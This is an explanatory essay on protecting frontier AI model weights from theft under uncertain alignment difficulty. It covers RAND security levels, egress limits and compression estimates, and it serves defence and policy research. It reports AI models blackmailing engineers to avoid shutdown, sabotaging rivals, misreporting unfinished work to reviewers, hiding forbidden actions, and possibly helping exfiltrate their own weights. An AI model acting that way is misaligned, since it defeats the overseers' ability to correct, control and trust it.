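# Securing AI model weights against theft, whether alignment proves easy or hard

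## Model weights, theft and the difficulty of alignment

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with its weights through many layers to predict the next piece of text. The weights start out close to random. Training adjusts them, first over trillions of words and then over many rounds of practice and correction, until the predictions become useful. Whatever the model can do afterwards, from writing software to planning an experiment, depends on its weights. They are stored in files, which anyone with read access can copy.

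Weight theft means copying a model's weight files without the developer's permission. The thief may be a criminal group, an employee or a foreign intelligence service. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, where they can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. They can't do any of this when a stolen copy runs on the thief's machines. At least one leading model has already leaked.

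### Costly to make, cheap to run

A model's weights combine everything expensive about making it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists computing power, training data and improvements in training methods. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are for old models, and they leave out most of what a developer spends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and basic research, and much of it was spent on finding out what works.

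A thief who takes a model's weights gets what the whole budget produced. According to RAND, running the copy then requires the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the plan of how the layers fit together, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), or about 750 words. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than ten trillion words of output. The thief does need a cluster of specialised chips, so a state or a company can do far more with stolen weights than a lone hobbyist can. But using a model costs far less than making one, and theft lets an attacker avoid the larger cost.

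Model weights are also among the easier things in an AI company to protect. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so moving them out takes time and produces traffic that a defender can notice. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and more people need to know it because researchers and engineers work on it every day. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights directly, since customers and most staff can use a model through an interface that doesn't expose the file. Developers never had exclusive control of much of their training data, because they scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers.

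Securing the weights of a commercial model is difficult because the model has to be online all day for millions of people, so the developer can't keep it offline. The case for guarding weights also applies only to those the developer has kept private. Some companies publish a model for anyone to download, and after that, protecting particular copies has no benefit.

### Alignment and misuse

How much harm a stolen model could do depends partly on the thief and partly on the model. Misuse is harm that people do using a model, such as running scams, breaking into computers or getting help with a biological weapon. Alignment is whether the model itself reliably does what its developers intend. A misaligned model pursues something else, perhaps while appearing to cooperate. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy by the company that makes Claude, uses chess to explain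 why people would struggle to oversee a system more capable than themselves. A novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's.

Solving alignment does not prevent the theft of model weights, or vice versa. If anything, a model that follows instructions faithfully is more useful to a criminal who obtains it. Sammy Martin argues in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) that if somebody will build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, and it is aligned, the danger of people misusing it is the same whether aligning it took a week or a decade. So the easier alignment is, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from misuse. This leaves open how large the danger from misuse is.

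### A range of difficulty

Alignment difficulty is the amount of work and time needed to make a very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. Nobody knows how much that is. Anthropic divided the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and the right course is to not build very advanced AI. Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the sensible response might be to halt AI progress while safety research catches up.

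Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, later compared the possible difficulty of alignment with that of other projects, such as building a steam engine or settling P versus NP, a famous unsolved question about the limits of efficient computation. Martin turned Olah's informal picture into ten levels, ordered by the kind of technique that would be enough:

- At level 1, models simply do the commonsense version of what they are told. Level 2 needs reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better-rated ones. Level 3 needs Constitutional AI, in which an AI does much of the rating.
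- Levels 4 and 5 call for ways of checking work that unaided people cannot check, with AI helping in the oversight and then in the research on oversight. Level 6 adds interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. At level 7 all of these fail routinely, and researchers have to learn from experiments on dangerous systems that they can still contain.
- From level 8 on, such experiments are useless or too risky. Researchers would need a theory in advance (8), or a replacement for deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models (9). At level 10 alignment is impossible.

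The steps are not equal, and Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. The break after level 3 probably matters most for interpreting the evidence, because beyond it good behaviour no longer proves that a model is aligned. A model that understands its situation well enough can earn perfect ratings by working out what the raters want to see.

Three reference points are enough for thinking about security:

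| Difficulty | What alignment takes | Scenario in Anthropic's statement | Level in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Present methods, properly applied | Optimistic | 1 to 3 |
| Intermediate | Much care and time, but a solution is within reach | Intermediate | 4 to 7 |
| Hard | Years of extra work, or no known solution | Near-pessimistic and pessimistic | 8 to 10 |

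The columns match only roughly, partly because people mean different things by a method that works "well enough". On a strict reading, the method must keep working however capable the AI becomes, while on a looser one it only has to align a system good enough to reduce the danger from later systems, for example by doing the next round of alignment research. Two researchers can therefore agree about every experiment and still place the problem at different points on the scale, because one of them expects AI to do the hardest part of the work.

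### Why experts disagree about where we are

Some researchers have become more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a journalist's survey of the field, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The case for optimism rests largely on two developments. Ten years ago researchers feared that machines would learn by trial and error without understanding what people care about, but today's models learn a good deal of that from human writing before anyone starts to correct them. Progress has also come in many small steps, so developers have been able to notice their mistakes and try again. Garriga-Alonso expects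 this to continue because he thinks no single new model is likely to be so much more capable than earlier ones that a failure would be irreversible.

The second argument depends on the mistakes staying visible. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, accepts most of the good news in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) and calls current models "pretty well aligned". But he argues that the hard version of the problem has not yet arisen. People can still read what a model did and judge it, and the written reasoning of the misbehaving models of 2025 tended to reveal what they were doing. Hubinger worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a business, because that rewards gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance of such training proving catastrophic at 20–25%, and nearly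 two years later he thought developers had barely begun it. He thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme on Olah's scale, somewhere between intermediate and hard.

Some of Hubinger's reassurance is now less convincing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also mentions AI systems attacking real people's computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Whether today's models are well aligned is also disputed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that play down problems in their work and write reports that persuade a reviewer they have finished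 when they have not. These reports sometimes persuaded even reviewers instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating.

These disputes depend on generalisation, that is, whether training that makes a model behave well in situations people can check also makes it behave well in situations they cannot. If it mostly does, alignment is probably near the easy end. Two experiments from 2026 suggest different answers.

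*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to correct a known fault in older Claude models. When placed in a fictional dilemma, they would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotage a rival's work. Training on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also gave the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice matched the best of the direct training with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas resembling the test. Its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in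 situations very different from that training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, comes closer to a clear negative result. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on as many about AIs choosing badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the two trained on the documents scored about the same as each other and no worse than the third. On tasks where the model acts by itself, the three versions' average scores were indistinguishable. In one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples, and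 the researchers had no good explanation.

The two results can both be right. OpenAI used one ready-made collection of stories and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Kutasov and colleagues wrote their material around the principles they wanted Claude to hold. Perhaps training on reasons generalises where training on examples does not. But nobody could have said beforehand which training would generalise, and that counts against confidence that alignment will prove easy. Neither experiment tests the case that experts disagree about, since both used models whose misconduct people can recognise when they see it. *Returning to ARC*, an essay from 2026, argues that most ways of preventing malicious behaviour will fail once people cannot recognise it even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the essay describes it as plausible that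 the methods will all fail together, before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Waiting for clearer evidence may not help. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios for alignment might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Companies that hold frontier weights face the same dilemma. They must decide how heavily to guard the weights without knowing whether their next model will be an obedient tool, dangerous mainly in the wrong hands, or a system they cannot control. What should these companies, and the governments that oversee them, do in the meantime?

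## The argument that weight security helps at every level of difficulty

Most plans for governing AI depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three. Cooperation between countries works best if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. One side's pursuit of a strategic advantage becomes more viable at moderate difficulty, or if time is short. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard. A government that doesn't know the difficulty can't tell which of these to prepare for. Protecting model weights looks like an exception, a measure worth taking whatever the answer is. Written out in full, the case for it has six premises:

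1. Capable actors want the weights of frontier models and could take them.
2. Protection lowers the chance that they succeed.
3. Theft does serious harm whether alignment is easy, intermediate or hard.
4. The harm would not arrive anyway by another route.
5. Protection does not cause equal harm of its own.
6. The cost is bearable, and developers have to pay it early.

If all six hold, developers should start now, without waiting to find out how hard alignment is.

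On the first premise, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said in a 2024 talk that advanced state hackers can compromise almost any target. These attacks are expensive, so the hackers have to choose their targets. How much they would spend to steal weights depends on the model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that selling access to a stolen copy would make much money. A more valuable target is an unreleased model that its developer already uses to speed up AI research.

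Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, disagrees with people who think that nothing can stop a determined state from stealing weights, or that any protection strong enough would slow research too much to be worthwhile. His main reason is that weights are bulky files that hardly anyone needs to handle directly. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, compares guarding weights with past attempts to control the Unix source code, cryptography and pirated music, and expects guarding them to matter less as models improve. If Muffett is right, premises 2 and 4 both fail.

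People disagree even about whether the side-effects of better security would be good or bad. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, argued in 2022 that it would ease the competitive pressure on AI developers. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* and Jordan's *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* raise the opposite possibility, that developers might race harder because a model nobody can steal is more valuable. As for cost, Ladish guessed that the strongest protection would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, thinks that building it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

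### Safety methods that do not survive theft

The claim that weight security helps at every level of difficulty depends on the third premise, which Ladish defended by considering two cases. If the stolen model is well aligned, the thief can still train away its refusals and use it as a weapon. Ladish's group removed the refusals from Llama 2, a model that Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. If the developer is unsure whether the model is aligned, most plans for getting useful work from it require a cautious operator. People who steal a model because they feel pressure to catch up are unlikely to be cautious.

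Stein-Perlman argues more bluntly that if the leading developer cannot keep critical models from leaking to people who will deploy them carelessly, then "approximately nothing else matters". The reasoning depends on which safety methods still work after a theft. Filters, monitoring and account controls stay with the developer. Refusal training is in the weights, but a thief can reverse it and has a motive to. Alignment is also in the weights, and a thief probably does not want to undo it. Stein-Perlman tentatively puts unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, in the same group as alignment. Only methods in this group still help after a theft, so building a model that is safe to have stolen is much harder than building one that is safe to deploy.

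Dan Braun reached a similar conclusion in October 2024 about AI control, a family of methods for getting useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its developer. He argued that models dangerous enough to need control are also likely to be capable enough for the best state hackers to want, and that current developers could not keep such hackers out. Control would then prevent serious harm in the next few years only under special conditions, such as the thieves applying strong controls of their own or scheming models being too weak to be worth a major operation. Replies to Braun extended the argument to any safety method that slows a developer down or is hard to operate. One reply applied it to alignment itself, since a developer whose aligned model leaks might have to rush to build a stronger and less trustworthy one to stay ahead.

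According to that reply, theft can also do harm through its effect on the victim. Stein-Perlman relies on this effect too in AI Lab Watch, arguing that if rivals can immediately steal an AI that greatly accelerates AI research, its developer cannot put much effort into safety without falling behind. Even a careful thief would do this harm. It matters most when alignment takes time, because the developer loses time it was counting on.

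Still, "approximately nothing else matters" is too strong. A stolen aligned model is dangerous because it obeys the thief, but that is a smaller problem than a model that obeys nobody. Perfect weight security would not help a developer that trains a misaligned model and gives it control of important work. And where safety methods require few resources, a developer can keep using them while competing with the thief. A reply to Braun called theft of a powerful AI much worse than no theft, but not "obviously fatal". It described a scenario in which China steals a powerful model, the two countries agree to slow down and contain their copies, and researchers use the time to find a better way to align it.

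It makes sense to see weight security as something that other measures depend on. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists information security alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes bad security among the conditions that could change when a leading project should pause. A pause achieves less if a rival can copy the paused model and keep developing it.

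### A formula and an example

Even if theft is harmful at every difficulty, protection may not be worthwhile at every difficulty. It prevents only some thefts, some of the harm would have happened anyway, and protection has costs and side-effects. A simple formula puts these together:

value = Σ P(d) × [Δp × H(d) × r(d) − X(d)] − C

The sum runs over the possible difficulties d, and P(d) is the probability of each. Δp is the amount by which protection lowers the probability of theft. H(d) is the harm a theft would do at difficulty d, and r(d) is the share of that harm that would not happen some other way. X(d) is the harm protection causes, such as extra racing or slower safety research. C is the cost, which is outside the brackets because the developer pays it before knowing the difficulty. If the total is positive, protecting the weights is better than leaving them as they are.

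The numbers below are made up for illustration and are in arbitrary units. Protection lowers the probability of theft by 0.4, say from 0.6 to 0.2, and costs 2 units.

| Difficulty | Harm of theft (H) | Share not arriving otherwise (r) | Harm prevented (0.4 × H × r) | Side-harms (X) | Result after the cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 40 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1 | 6.6 |
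| Hard | 60 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 8 | −0.4 |

If the three difficulties are equally likely, the average is 2.4, so the measure is good on average but slightly harmful in the hard case. Theft does the most harm in that case, but the example assumes that more of that harm would happen even without theft, perhaps because a rival would soon have trained an equally dangerous model. It also assumes that protection has large side-harms when alignment is hard, because racing is most dangerous then.

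Small changes can reverse these results. In the hard case, raising r from 0.4 to 0.42 makes the result just positive. In the easy case, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.3, as might happen if published models followed closely behind the frontier, turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 0.6. The average changes less easily, but it depends heavily on how well the protection works. If Δp is only 0.2 and nothing else changes, the average falls to about −1.5. On these numbers, a developer that pays for strong security but gets mediocre security would have done better to buy none. The average breaks even at a Δp of roughly 0.28.

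The formula's terms are also less separate than it implies. Banerjee points out that an attacker who can take a model's weights has probably also taken many of the developer's algorithmic insights (its methods and know-how). Guarding only the weights would then leave the thief another route to a similar model, which lowers r. Ladish expects some companies will not pay for strong protection even if others do. A thief could target the least protected company, so one company's spending prevents less harm than the same effort across the industry. Δp could also vary with the difficulty of alignment, since a misaligned model might help move its own weights out of the developer's systems.

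### Four meanings of a robust measure

People who call weight security "robust" to uncertainty about alignment may mean any of four things, and the example separates them.

The strongest version of the claim is that protection is better at every level of alignment difficulty. Decision theorists call this dominance, and if it held, the decision to protect weights would not depend on how hard alignment is. In the example, protection has a small negative value in one case, which is enough to refute dominance. Premise 3 can't establish dominance by itself, because the harm that protection prevents must exceed its costs and side-harms at every level of difficulty.

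A weaker claim is that protection is better on average. This requires probabilities, which researchers dispute, but rough ones are often enough. Someone might think alignment is probably hard and divide the remaining probability evenly between easy and intermediate. With the numbers in the table, that person would have to be more than about 90% sure of the hard case for the average effect of protection to be negative, so two people could disagree sharply about alignment and still agree to protect the weights.

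A third meaning avoids settling on one set of probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines how analysts advise people to choose under "deep uncertainty", where they can list the possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood. Analysts often recommend looking for a strategy with small regret across a wide range of futures. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best available choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. In the example, the largest regret from protecting the weights is 0.4, which occurs if alignment is hard. The largest regret from leaving them unprotected is 6.6, which occurs if alignment is intermediate. Protection therefore has the smaller maximum regret, even though it isn't better in every case. However, this compares only two options, and a cheaper or stronger kind of protection might do better than either.

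Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that such rules do without probabilities. One rule they discuss, the domain criterion, considers every way of assigning probabilities to the cases and picks the option that comes out best under the most assignments. In the example, protection comes out best under about 98% of them. But the rule counts every assignment equally, and someone with good reason to believe one that makes the hard case almost certain should not care how many others there are. A rule that considers only the worst case would reject protection if the worst outcomes happen when alignment is hard, because protection makes that case slightly worse.

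The last meaning is that protection keeps an option open. A developer builds the protections for its weights now and decides later whether to switch them on. Stein-Perlman recommends this for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Running a company at SL5 would slow its work, and Stein-Perlman does not think it is necessary yet. But a company that waits until it is necessary will be too late. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that aims to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years.

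The option to use the protection is worth more than a firm commitment to use it only if the developer would sometimes leave it off. In the example, the developer would always use it, because even in the hard case, switching it on once it is built prevents 9.6 of harm and causes 8, for a net gain of 1.6. Now suppose that the side-harms in the hard case are 12 instead of 8, and that they arise only when the protection is running. A developer committed to using it would lose 4.4 in the hard case, and its average over the three cases would fall to about 1.1. If the developer could leave it off, it would lose only the 2 it spent on building, and would average about 1.9.

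That advantage depends on learning that alignment is hard before having to decide, and the evidence may not come in time. Rivals may also respond to the building work itself, which would cause some of the side-harms even if no one switches the protection on. A developer can still reduce the initial effort by choosing what to build first. Stein-Perlman expects AI to greatly speed up some kinds of security work before SL5 is necessary, and suggests that companies might focus for now on work that AI will not speed up much, and on whatever would let AI do the rest.

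## Five levels of protection and how they work

How much a protection lowers the chance of theft depends on the thief. Two-step logins stop most amateurs but barely slow a foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report therefore grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states), and matches each grade with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. People in the field still use this scale, and the engineers now writing a technical standard for SL5 took the standard's name and goal from it.

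RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the others came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. RAND used their suggestions and published cases to list 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer break-ins, such as exploiting faulty software, using stolen passwords or finding a forgotten, poorly protected copy. The other five cover methods specific to AI; eavesdropping and ways into isolated networks; physical intrusion; tampering through suppliers; and the recruitment or blackmail of staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in.

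### How the experts scored attackers

The experts rated how feasible each method is for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is roughly the chance that a single operation would succeed with the method against an ordinary technology company with only SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

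The scores are less precise than they look. Some experts gave ranges or only comments, so RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion and not an average. The experts agreed more about the weaker attackers and digital break-ins than about OC4 and OC5, spying, physical intrusion and supply chains. They disagreed even more about defences. Some thought SL3 would hold against everyone, while others thought no system would ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

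The best operations leave little public evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public. Estimates of how well protection works against criminals can therefore draw on a good deal of shared experience, while estimates for the strongest states depend on the judgement of people who disagree. Those states are the attackers who matter most for the argument about weight security.

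| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Two-step logins, regular updates, a standard cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good practice applied everywhere, encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside testers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal staff | Few copies, restricted interfaces, two independent layers of defence |
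| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physical isolation of the weights, output limits in hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or sealed hardware for the weights, eight independent layers |

### From good practice to isolation

Little in SL1 and SL2 is specific to AI, and RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in them. A company reaches SL2 by applying well-known security measures without leaving gaps. It still has almost no defence against its own employees, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level.

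At SL3 the developer assumes that the attacker already has some access, either as an employee or through an employee's computer. Most of the new measures give fewer people less access. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make copies of their own. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights at all. Everyone else works through an interface that makes copying hard, of which RAND describes three kinds:

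- A fixed set of functions that the security team has checked. Customers send text and receive text, for example, and trusted researchers can fine-tune the model without reading its weights.
- A server on which researchers run whatever code they like, but which releases very little data, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights in a year.
- A room of computers with no outside connection, where up to 50 people can work on the weights freely but can't bring in or take out any device.

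For the restricted server, the cap on the whole server's output matters far more than the quota for each person. In RAND's example, each approved researcher can take out 1 gigabyte of output a month, so a dishonest researcher would need more than 160 years to copy a 2-terabyte model. But RAND also suggests a ceiling of perhaps 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the model.

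Some of the experts insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces make the disagreement less important, because someone who can use the weights without reading them poses much less risk. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence. Each must hold even if the other fails completely, and if testers break one, the company treats it as a failure of the whole system.

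SL4 is designed to defend against state attackers, who may know of many software flaws that nobody else does. At the most critical points, the developer therefore builds protection into hardware instead of relying on software. The weights stay on machines that are physically separate from everything else, which could be one server or an entire data centre. Every connection to the outside runs through simple, specialised chips that handle only a few kinds of request. A physical limit, such as a cable that can't carry much data, keeps the total output in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights. RAND also asks for a security team of about 100 people with the authority to overrule other departments. At least ten of them should have direct experience of state hackers. These measures slow the company's own work, and the experts argued about them most.

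### Protecting weights while a chip is using them

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit between machines. But a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the surrounding computer may then be able to read them. Confidential computing addresses this by using a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the computer cannot read. The hardware also produces cryptographic evidence of which code is running there, so that a key server, for instance, can withhold keys from a machine that somebody has altered.

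RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next important step, though they disagreed about much else. RAND sets three conditions it must meet to protect model weights. The protected area where the model runs must resist physical attack as well as hostile software. The key that unlocks the weights must be generated inside that area and never leave it. The area must also run only code that auditors have approved in advance, and that code must be able to output only the model's answer. In 2024, confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attack.

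For SL5, RAND proposed going further with a sealed module that can run and fine-tune a model but has no function for releasing its weights. Banks and certificate authorities (the organisations that verify websites' identities) already keep their most valuable keys in devices of this kind, but RAND knew of none for AI models. This work still has to be done. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth.

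### What SL5 would look like

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and left much of its design open. In March 2026, Thiergart's task force, whose technical side had grown to about 100 people, released a first attempt to fill in that design. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to spend it.

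In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues avoid the difficulty of keeping a commercial model online by focusing on a model that can work without the internet. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more used internally than sold to customers.

The design places weight enclaves inside a larger network, which has no external connections and is where the company does its research. The network can link several buildings, but traffic between them has to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. The enclaves hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including those for training the model, running it and studying its internals. Only code that has passed tests and been cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. Experiments conducted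 by the AI models take place outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the wider network.

Hardware caps the data that can leave an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network connects one enclave directly to another. For larger transfers, staff have to carry the data on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main unsolved questions.

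The chips that run the model, called accelerators, have to protect it from the computer they sit in, called the host. Data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation, and encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. It also encrypts what it sends to neighbouring chips, and has to resist someone who physically opens it. No chip on the market does all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, the memory protection depends on a secure area in the host's own processor. Chip makers' security promises also don't cover physical attacks, and current chips can't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the need to trust the host's processor, so the idea is at least workable.

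Staff would fall into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs. Two people would have to approve critical operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a hostile state's agents, and think governments may have to help. Stronger chips would not solve this vetting problem, since two approved employees who both work for the same foreign service would satisfy the rule about pairs.

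### How long a theft would take

Caps on outgoing data, or egress limits, appear at SL3, SL4 and SL5, and unlike most security measures they allow a fairly simple calculation. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the idea in 2024. Because model weights are so large, a strict enough cap could keep them in place even if the attacker had complete control of the servers, and a cap is easier to enforce than most defences because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. The time needed to copy a model is:

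time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ (compression factor × bits per second)

The 8 converts bytes to bits. The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. For a 2-terabyte model, the formula gives these times:

| Outgoing speed | No compression | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | under 3 minutes |
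| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 116 days | 18.5 days |

Over the slowest connection, an uncompressed model would take five years to copy and would be obsolete by then. The other columns come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which found that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Developers rarely compress their models this much because they need copies that run efficiently straight away, whereas a thief can repair a damaged copy later with some extra training. The tests used small models, and the figures near 100 are extrapolations, but the results suggest that larger models may compress even better.

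Compression weakens the limits that RAND's framework sets on how much data can leave a network, although RAND did tell companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. At a limit of 5% of the model's size a year, stealing an uncompressed model would take 20 years. If a thief can make it 16 times smaller, the theft takes 15 months, and at 100 times smaller about 10 weeks. For a completely isolated SL5 network, RAND allows 50 gigabytes out a month. A 2-terabyte model compressed 100 times is 20 gigabytes, which fits within one month's allowance, so the defence would depend mostly on the people who have to approve each transfer.

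A slow leak also gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, p, so a thief who needs T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a thief who needs 18.5 days succeeds 83% of the time, one who needs 116 days succeeds 31% of the time, and one who needs five years has practically no chance.

### The data that customers need

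A company that sells access to a model can't set the cap below what its customers use. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on an AI safety forum, estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. A cap just high enough for the customers would delay a thief by about a day. At that rate, OpenAI would use up SL4's yearly limit for a 2-terabyte model, 100 gigabytes, in less than two and a half hours.

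The company could spread its customers over many sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, but it would need more than 3,000 sites. An attacker with access to 20 of them could copy a different twentieth of the model from each and have the whole model in a year. Such problems help explain why limits on output caused what RAND calls "heated debate", with some experts calling them incredibly useful and others both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Anthropic has still adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg, a researcher who has worked on several of these defences.

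The one-day figure is too pessimistic in one respect. A reader of the post pointed out that a thief who used the whole connection would block every customer request to OpenAI for 24 hours, which someone would surely notice. A careful thief can use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods. But then the protection depends on how much spare capacity the company has and how quickly its staff react, and a physical cap was attractive because it depended on neither.

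Defenders can also compress the model's answers, which lets them lower the cap on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduced answers to about 3% of their original size by having a model restate them briefly and then encoding them with the help of a language model. At that rate, a cap of a terabyte a day could fall to 30 gigabytes, and a thief would need about a month instead of a day to take out a terabyte of uncompressed weights. If the thief compressed the weights by a factor of 16, the theft would take about two days.

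The paper also tests a much more extreme method. A small model drafts an answer, asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises. Only the ten replies, one bit each, have to cross the boundary. On the easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed but the stronger models could solve. When it answered its own questions, it still solved 19% to 67% of them, so most of the improvement came from reconsidering its answer rather than from the stronger model's knowledge. On these results, ten bits do not replace access to the stronger model.

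The SL5 draft has an easier task because it doesn't have to serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, summarising results inside the enclave, or sending out only a plan that a weaker model can carry out. They say the output cap works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and that otherwise a company needs other controls.

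### Checking that the answers are genuine

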